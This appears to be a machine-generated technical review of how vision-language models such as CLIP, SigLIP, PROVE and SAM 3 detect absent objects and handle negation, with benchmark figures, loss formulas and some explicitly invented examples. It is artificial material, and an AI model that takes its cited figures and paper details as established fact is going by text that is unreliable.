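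The comparisons aren't independent, because many captions contain the same false objects, so the rate for a single comparison is probably lower than 94%. *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* later found a rate of 40.2% for added things, which suggests that the single-comparison rate could be much lower.

OHD-Caps also mixes two kinds of error, inserted objects and omitted ones. A caption that leaves out the sofa is still true, so ranking it below the full caption shows a sensible preference for detail rather than detection of an absent object. Results for only the 21 captions with inserted objects would be more informative here.

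Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned CLIP on 16,000 images with false captions of the same kind. Most of the gain came from adding these captions to the contrastive loss, which raised ViT-B/32 from 14.3% to 80.1%. Two further loss terms raised it to 82.5%. One requires the correct caption to score higher than every wrong one by a margin, and the other requires a slightly altered caption to score higher than the caption of an unrelated image.

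With only 160 training images, a larger model improved from about 20% to 60%. CLIP may already have had most of the necessary information, as the experiments on binding suggest. But GPT-4 wrote all the altered captions, and the model may have learned to recognise GPT-4's style. Scoring the captions with a blank image would show how much of the gain depends on the picture.

Some evidence suggests that style doesn't account for all of the gain. Liu and colleagues put the fine-tuned image encoder into LLaVA-1.5, a chat model, and asked it whether particular objects were in a picture. This test doesn't use CLIP's text encoder. On nocaps pictures, in one of two training set-ups, the share of "yes" answers fell from 65.6% to 52.3% (the correct share was 50%). We calculate from their figures that false yeses fell from about 39% to 20% of the absent objects, while missed objects rose from about 8%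 to 15% of the present ones. Part of the change is therefore a greater tendency to answer "no", but overall accuracy also rose, from 76.7% to 82.6%.

Fine-tuning had little average effect on ordinary classification, but it lowered ImageNet accuracy from 63.3% to 60.5% for ViT-B/32 and from 76.6% to 72.8% for the larger model.

### "A horse" against "no horse"

*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) found that CLIP gives phrases like "a dog" and "no dog" nearly the same vector. Because "no" doesn't reverse the meaning of the text vector, we can't reliably avoid cut-offs by checking whether "a horse" or "no horse" scores higher.

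In an invented example, a photograph with a horse scores 0.26 for "a horse" and 0.25 for "no horse". Without the horse, the scores drop to 0.16 and 0.155. "A horse" still scores higher, and the softmax gives it a probability of 62% even though there is no horse. The drop from 0.26 to 0.16 is the useful information, but it is lost because the softmax only compares the two prompts on the same image.

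Alhamoud and colleagues tested this with a benchmark called NegBench. In one of its tasks, the model chooses among four descriptions of an image, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. On photographs from the VOC2007 collection, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct description named something present, but only 3% of the time when it just said that something was absent.

Ignoring "not" would be enough to produce the 3%. For a picture of a horse, the right answer might be "This image does not include a bicycle" and a wrong one "This image does not include a horse." A model that ignores "not" scores the second higher, because the picture shows a horse.

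Larger models did no better. Medical models had the same problem when choosing between a statement that a chest X-ray shows lung opacity and one that it doesn't. Accuracy was 15.8% lower for BioMedCLIP and 33.2% lower for CONCH than when they chose between two named conditions.

Alhamoud and colleagues blame training captions, which seldom mention what a picture lacks. They fine-tuned CLIP on millions of captions that do. Its accuracy on the COCO questions rose from 39.2% to 47.3%, and to 54.4% when the training also included multiple-choice questions. Searches with a negated caption returned the right image among the first five results 57.8% of the time, up from 48.0%. Fine-tuning on the same images with ordinary captions reached 54.5%, so most of the gain in search didn't come from the negated captions. *Bi-MCQ* (2026) argues that scarce data is only part of the problem, and that the way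 models compare images with texts also has to change.

Pokhrel and colleagues avoid the word "no" altogether. To score "no bicycle", they take the score e for "bicycle" and reflect it around the cut-off c:

score("no bicycle") = 2c − e

When c is 0.215, a picture that scores 0.19 for "bicycle" scores 0.24 for "no bicycle". For the questions in NegBench, the method also divides the picture into a grid and uses the region with the strongest response, so that a small object still affects the score.

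For COCO questions whose correct answer only denies something, this raised the accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-B/32 from 6.8% to 68.1%. Setting the reference point with the objects named in the other answers raised it to 84.5%, but this version again chooses among alternatives. When Pokhrel and colleagues took the evidence about objects from a different picture, this version still got 48.6% of the questions right, so the form of the answers provides a good deal of information about which one is correct.

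The reflection adds no new information about absence, because it only reverses the order of the scores for "bicycle" and depends on the same cut-off. Pokhrel and colleagues say that weak evidence of presence isn't proof of absence, since the object may be hidden or the model may have failed to detect it. On another set of 534 sentence pairs that affirm or deny that something exists, their method with CLIP's scores was right on up to 77.6%, compared with 69.3% for plain CLIP. With OWL-ViT's confidence in place of CLIP's score, it reached about 82%.

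### SigLIP's zero point

CLIP's training only compares pairs within a batch, so it sets no particular score for a match. *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (2023) introduces a model, SigLIP, whose training treats each pair as a separate yes-or-no question. The model turns the cosine into a probability that the image and the text belong together:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(γ·cos + b))

SigLIP learns the scale γ and the bias b. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) gives their values for SigLIP ViT-B/16 as 117.3 and −12.9. The probability is therefore 50% when the cosine is 12.9 / 117.3 ≈ 0.11. At 0.09 it is about 9%, and at 0.13 about 91%. CLIP has no bias term, so its formula provides no such 50% point.

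When two objects are both absent, SigLIP's sigmoid can give a better answer than a softmax. If "bicycle" and "car" have cosines of 0.07 and 0.05, SigLIP assigns them probabilities of 0.9% and 0.09%, which rejects both. But *BiCLIP* (2026) notes that people who classify images with SigLIP typically apply a softmax. The bias then cancels out because it is the same for every prompt, and "bicycle" gets 91%.

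SigLIP learned to recognise which caption came with which image, so a score of 50% doesn't mean that an object is as likely to be present as absent. If a training batch contains two photographs of horses, the caption of one counts as wrong for the other, even if it is true. Each image in a batch also has one right caption and thousands of wrong ones, so the bias starts at −10, which gives an image and a text whose embeddings are at right angles a probability of about 1 in 22,000. A horse in the background could easily score below 50% because few people would caption that photograph "a horse".

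The wrong captions in SigLIP's training also come from other images, so most are easy to rule out. Its zero point should therefore be better at rejecting the prompt "a bicycle" for a photograph of a kitchen than "a racket" for a photograph of an empty tennis court.

The evidence on this is indirect. SigLIP did better than CLIP on OHD-Caps, but its loss may not be the reason. MetaCLIP, which uses CLIP's loss with better data, also beat CLIP, and SigLIP L/16 is larger than CLIP ViT-L/14. On the COCO questions with negation, Pokhrel and colleagues found that SigLIP and the newer SigLIP 2 scored between 25.1% and 28.9%, close to guessing. Both tests compare captions with one another, so neither uses the zero point.

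*Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (2026) uses SigLIP's own probabilities. For each image, it lists classes from most to least probable until their combined probability passes a fixed level. The lists averaged 568 classes for SigLIP, compared with roughly 5 to 27 for models that use a softmax. With a softmax applied, SigLIP's lists shrank to about 5. The method doesn't suit SigLIP's original probabilities, because they don't have to add up to one, so the long lists don't show that a yes-or-no decision at 50% would fail. But the lists do suggest that the sum of the probabilities varies widely between images, which is a bad sign for using the same cut-off everywhere. In a small study of body postures, *Language as a Label* (2025) also found SigLIP's confidence less well calibrated than that of models trained with a softmax.

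A simple, direct test would be to score the names of all 80 COCO categories on each photograph and count how many present objects score below a cosine of 0.11 and how many absent ones score above it. The test should separate absent objects that often share a scene with the pictured objects from those that don't, because an average over both would mostly reflect the easy cases.

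## Models trained to return nothing when the object is absent

CLIP's training never marks an object as missing, which helps explain why no cut-off on its score detects absence reliably. One remedy is to train a model on prompts that match nothing in the image. PROVE, an adapter that leaves CLIP itself unchanged, is trained this way. So is SAM 3, a newer model that outlines whatever a short phrase names, but on a much larger scale. Both reject many absent objects, though PROVE still accepts about a third of them. Experiments on SAM 3 suggest that including absent prompts in training matters more than adding a special component to detect absence.

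### Phrases with no target

Training a model to return nothing when the object is absent requires a dataset in which some phrases describe objects that aren't in the image. MaskCLIP, a 2022 method for outlining objects with CLIP, didn't use such a dataset and instead removed prompts whose confidence fell below a threshold. In referring segmentation, where a model outlines the object that a phrase describes, the usual datasets contained only phrases for objects in the image.

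*GRES* (2023) added phrases that refer to several objects and phrases that refer to nothing in the image. Each sample has an image, a phrase, a mask of the target and a yes-or-no label that marks whether the phrase has no target. When there is no target, the correct mask is empty. A model that can do this task could search many photographs for the ones that contain the object a phrase describes.

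The dataset, gRefCOCO, uses COCO photographs. *GREx* (2026), which extends the benchmark, counts 259,859 phrases for 19,994 images, and 34,537 phrases (13%) have no target. *Latent Expression Generation for Referring Image Segmentation and Grounding* (2025) gives 32,202 phrases without a target out of 278,232, presumably for a different release. The same paper adds an "empty token" to a segmentation model and trains it to predict whether the phrase has a target. According to the survey *Multimodal Referring Segmentation* (2025), researchers have since extended the task to video and 3D scenes.

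Good phrases for objects absent from the image are hard to collect. *GREx* reports that the ones annotators wrote often differed considerably from phrases for objects that were present. If these differences remain in the dataset, a model could learn to reject a phrase by its wording and ignore the image.

### Evidence for and against each patch

*PROVE* argues that an ordinary heat map has to highlight something even when the named object is absent, so a bright spot may not mean the object is there. In its example, Grad-ECLIP, CLIP Surgery and the other methods it compares still produce bright peaks for the prompt "car" on a photograph without a car.

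This argument is too strong, because each map in the example is stretched to its own range. An unstretched Grad-ECLIP map can be blank, as the map for "white" was on the photograph of horses. The paper's own results also show that the highest value on a Grad-ECLIP map tends to be lower when the object is absent. However, this difference is too unreliable to identify absent objects on its own.

PROVE adds a small network to a frozen CLIP ViT-B/16. For each of the 196 patches, the network receives CLIP's patch feature, the patch's value on the Grad-ECLIP map, and the text vector. Two attention layers then combine information across patches, so the rest of the picture can affect each patch's result.

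The network estimates r_i, the share of patch i that belongs to the named object. It returns two amounts of evidence, e_i⁺ for a high share and e_i⁻ for a low one, each between 0 and 20. Together they define a Beta distribution, which gives the probability of every possible share from 0 to 1:

r_i ~ Beta(α_i, β_i), where α_i = 1 + e_i⁺ and β_i = 1 + e_i⁻

With no evidence, α and β are both 1 and all shares are equally likely. The mean of the distribution gives the patch's brightness on PROVE's map. A second quantity, vacuity, measures the lack of evidence:

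mean = α / (α + β)

vacuity = 2 / (α + β)

Vacuity is 1 when there is no evidence and falls as evidence builds up in either direction. The evidence in these examples is invented.

| Patch | Evidence for | Evidence against | Mean | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the object | 14 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |
| On the background | 0 | 14 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Half covered by the object | 14 | 14 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
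| Little evidence | 0.5 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| No evidence | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |

The patch with little evidence has a mean of 0.60, which is above 0.5, so PROVE counts it as part of the object. An ordinary map would show only that mean, but the vacuity of 0.80 shows that almost no evidence supports it.

A patch with no evidence has a mean of 0.5, so it is brighter than background that PROVE has confidently rejected. If the training worked perfectly, the map for an absent object would be an even grey rather than black. Stretching the map's contrast would bring back the bright spots, so it needs to be shown alongside the vacuity.

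### Training PROVE on absent objects

When the object is present, PROVE's main loss compares each patch's distribution with the share of the patch that the true mask covers. This builds up evidence for patches on the object and against patches on the background. Another term penalizes evidence in the wrong direction.

When the object is absent, the loss pulls every patch back towards having no evidence. It measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the patch's distribution and Beta(1, 1), which is 0 when the two are the same. If all the evidence is in favour, the divergence is

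ln α − (α − 1) / α

This gives about 1.77 for the patch on the object in the table and 0.07 for the patch with little evidence. The background patch also gets 1.77, from the same formula with β in place of α. In a picture without the object, PROVE therefore incurs a loss for confidently rejecting a patch, even though the rejection is correct. The paper's reason is that confident rejections already occur around objects that are present, so a different pattern is needed when the object is absent.

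To decide whether the object is absent, PROVE finds the patch with the largest total α + β and reports absence if that total is below a threshold. Evidence for and against the object counts equally, so a patch that clearly contains no car is treated as a sign that there is a car elsewhere in the picture. This works only because the model is trained to make confident rejections only in pictures that contain the object. Using α alone would be more intuitive, but it did slightly worse, with an AUROC of 0.829 against 0.849 on one test set and 0.801 against 0.813 on the other.

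### A third of the absent objects get through

PROVE's training set contains about 209,000 gRefCOCO phrases, 9.1% of which have no target in the image. One test set has about 19,000 phrases, mostly for people, and the other has about 16,000 for other objects. The threshold for returning nothing was set on separate validation data, where it had to keep at least 90% of the objects that were present.

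| Test set | Method | AUROC | Absent objects rejected | Present objects kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Grad-ECLIP, highest value | 0.682 | 57.0% | 71.1% |
| People | Control without Beta distributions | 0.823 | 64.3% | 86.4% |
| People | PROVE | 0.849 | 65.7% | 92.8% |
| Objects | Grad-ECLIP, highest value | 0.746 | 51.8% | 85.3% |
| Objects | Control without Beta distributions | 0.789 | 67.1% | 74.9% |
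| Objects | PROVE | 0.813 | 66.9% | 86.9% |

The control has the same network but returns a single probability for each patch. Most of PROVE's gain over Grad-ECLIP also appears in the control, so that part comes from the training rather than from the Beta distributions. PROVE's AUROC is about 0.025 higher than the control's on both test sets. This difference is larger than the standard deviations across PROVE's five training runs (0.010 and 0.006), but the control's results have no standard deviations to compare.

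The paper is also unclear about how the control was trained. In one passage the control has the same supervision on absent objects as PROVE, and in another it lacks the loss for absent objects. If the control in the table had less of this supervision, the comparison overstates the benefit of the Beta distributions.

Removing the loss for absent objects lowered PROVE's AUROC from 0.83 to 0.56 on people and from 0.80 to 0.57 on objects, close to guessing. The method evidently needs training on absent objects. The result is weaker support for pulling patches towards no evidence in particular, because without this loss the network learns nothing from the absent examples. *PROVE* presents the lack of a dedicated presence classifier as an advantage, but the method still needs labels that mark the phrases without a target.

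The reliability of PROVE's rejections depends on how often prompts name absent objects. If 100 out of 1,000 prompts named something absent, then at the rates for the objects test set, PROVE would correctly reject 67 of them and wrongly reject 118 of the 900 prompts that named something present. Only 36% of its rejections would be correct. If half the prompts named something absent, 84% would be correct.

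PROVE may also do worse on other kinds of data. On the people test set, its brightest patch fell on the object 85.5% of the time, compared with 55.2% for Grad-ECLIP. But Grad-ECLIP did better on two datasets that PROVE had not trained on, scoring 82.0% to PROVE's 76.4% on Flickr30k Entities and 58.6% to 51.2% on PhraseCut. The paper reports absence detection only on gRefCOCO.

### When only the attribute is missing

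The results don't separate phrases that name an absent object from phrases that give a present object a false attribute. PROVE could therefore reject "car" in a picture without cars and still accept "white horse" in a picture of brown horses. The average would hide this weakness if most of the phrases without a target refer to absent objects.

Either result is plausible. The Grad-ECLIP map that PROVE starts from barely changes when "white" is added to "horse", so it provides little information about the attribute. But PROVE also receives the patch features and the text vector, and its network may be able to use attribute information in them that the cosine misses, as LABCLIP does.

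A direct test would give PROVE three phrases for each photograph of a brown horse: "brown horse", "white horse" and "bicycle". If it rejected "bicycle" much more often than "white horse", it would mainly be detecting missing objects. Repeating the test with a blank image would show how much of the decision comes from the wording.

### SAM 3's separate presence decision

*SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from Meta that outlines every object matching a short phrase, such as "striped cat". Its image and text encoders start with contrastive training, much like CLIP's, on 5.4 billion image-text pairs. Another network combines the image features with the text before SAM 3 locates any objects.

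SAM 3 proposes up to 200 candidate objects and gives each a score. A separate component, the presence token, estimates whether the phrase fits anything in the picture. The final score of candidate i is the product of two probabilities:

P(i matches) = P(i matches | phrase is present) × P(phrase is present)

Suppose the best candidate for "white horse" is a brown horse that scores 0.9, but the presence probability is 0.1. The final score is the product, 0.09, which is below the 0.5 that Carion and colleagues require in their tests, so SAM 3 returns nothing. With a presence probability of 0.95, the same candidate would have a final score of 0.86, and SAM 3 would outline it.

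The candidates' scores therefore don't need to show whether the phrase fits the picture. Carion and colleagues train the candidates only on pictures that contain the object, and the presence token on pictures with and without it. Also training the candidates to give low scores for absent objects, which is the usual practice, made both detection and location slightly worse.

Most training phrases that name absent things are hard negatives, which Carion and colleagues define as those for which an earlier version of SAM 3 outlined something anyway. In their main human-checked dataset, 88.5% of the image-phrase pairs are negative, compared with 9.1% in PROVE's training.

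Separate experiments tested the presence token and the hard negatives. In the table, presence accuracy is the Matthews correlation between SAM 3's yes-or-no decisions and the true answers, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Location accuracy is an F1 score that covers only phrases with a matching object. The combined score is the product of the two.

| Version of SAM 3 | Presence accuracy | Location accuracy | Combined score |
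|---|---|---|---|
| Without presence token | 0.77 | 65.4 | 50.7 |
| With presence token | 0.82 | 63.4 | 52.2 |
| No hard negatives | 0.44 | 62.4 | 28.3 |
| 5 hard negatives per image | 0.62 | 62.9 | 39.4 |
| 15 hard negatives per image | 0.67 | 62.4 | 41.8 |
| 30 hard negatives per image | 0.68 | 62.8 | 43.0 |

The first two rows used a different set-up from the last four, so the absolute values aren't comparable between the two groups. Even so, hard negatives raised presence accuracy by 0.24, while the presence token, which had a higher starting point, raised it by only 0.05. The first five hard negatives per image produced three quarters of the 0.24 gain.

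Location accuracy hardly changed as the number of hard negatives grew. A model can therefore locate objects well and still be poor at rejecting absent ones, and a test that only names objects in the image won't reveal the problem. The presence token lowered location accuracy slightly, by 2 points.

Carion and colleagues also report results for a group of phrases about attributes, which PROVE's tests lack. SAM 3's location accuracy on these phrases was 71.0, tied for the best of seven groups, but its presence accuracy was 0.76, below the average of 0.82. SAM 3 seems to find the right objects when the phrase is true but has more trouble rejecting false ones. The groups may differ in other ways, such as how hard their negatives are.

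Carion and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to check SAM 3's outlines. When that model supplied the presence score in place of SAM 3, presence accuracy on attributes rose from 0.76 to 0.91, close to the human figure of 0.95. The images evidently contain enough information to reject most of the false phrases, so the weak point is SAM 3's own presence decision. These figures don't cover long descriptions, because SAM 3 handles only simple phrases with one or two attributes.

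### Fine-tuning without absent prompts

A model that has learned to reject absent objects can lose that ability. In *SAM3-LoRA*, Malaisree, Youwai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned SAM 3 to find cracks, concrete spalling (where pieces have broken off) and water ingress in tunnel linings. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

Ordinary labelled datasets list only the objects in each picture, so every training prompt made from the labels has a match. The loss on the presence probability p for such a prompt is −log p, so the model can minimise it by predicting p = 1 for everything. Malaisree and colleagues found that after such training, the prompt "car" still returned the crack.

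Adding a few absent prompts didn't fully solve the problem. When Malaisree and colleagues chose absent damage types at random, the model came to outline the same region for all three damage prompts. They then used every absent type for every picture. For example, a picture that showed only water ingress was also paired with the prompts "crack" and "concrete spalling", for which the model should return nothing. This required no new labels because the dataset already recorded which types each picture contained.

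They also added up to three everyday words per picture, such as "person" and "bicycle", from a list of twenty. Training the text encoder on so few words had weakened SAM 3's ability to reject absent concepts, so they kept the encoder frozen. They expect the resulting model to reject words outside the list too, because the encoder places "plane" close to "car" and far from "crack". They warn that the model may still return the crack when prompted with a near-synonym such as "fracture".

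Malaisree and colleagues don't report how often the remedy works. All ten of their accuracy measures use prompts with a matching object, so a model that outlined the crack for every word could still do well on them. The failure the remedy is meant to fix is plausible, given the loss and SAM 3's large gain from hard negatives.

### What rejection costs

A model that can return nothing will sometimes do so when the object is there. At its chosen threshold, PROVE rejected 7% of the people and 13% of the objects that were present. In one of Malaisree and colleagues' pictures, SAM 3 before fine-tuning outlined an area of spalling roughly correctly, but its presence score was too low, so the result counted as a complete miss. Showing the best candidate with the presence score would let a person notice such errors. Users of SAM 3 can also set the presence probability to 1 when they already know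 the object is there, for example when counting.

The choice of negatives also matters, because a wrong one teaches the model to ignore something that is present. Malaisree and colleagues removed "water" from their list of everyday words for this reason, and they note that "road" would be unsuitable for pictures of damaged pavement. In open-ended data, someone has to check that the named thing is absent. For specialised food terms, this took 71 seconds per phrase when people worked without help. It took 6 seconds in the full process that Carion and colleagues built, where models do the checking and people correct the remaining errors.

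Users can also supply negative examples when they run a model. *T-Rex-Omni* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that takes example images instead of text. A user looking for Chihuahuas can also mark a muffin as something to avoid. The detector then takes each candidate's similarity to the target and subtracts 0.3 times its similarity to the closest negative example. This helps only with look-alikes that the user or the system supplies as negative examples.

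Training also changes what the map explains. PROVE leaves CLIP and its matching score unchanged, but its map comes from a network trained on outlines of real objects. A bright patch on the map therefore probably belongs to the named object, but it didn't necessarily raise CLIP's score. The paper doesn't test PROVE without the Grad-ECLIP map, so it is unclear how much that map contributes to PROVE's. SAM 3 is even further removed from CLIP's score, because its encoders change during training and its decision doesn't use that score.

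Even if PROVE correctly reports that a photograph of brown horses contains no white horse, explaining why CLIP gives the photograph a high score for "white horse" still requires a method such as Grad-ECLIP.
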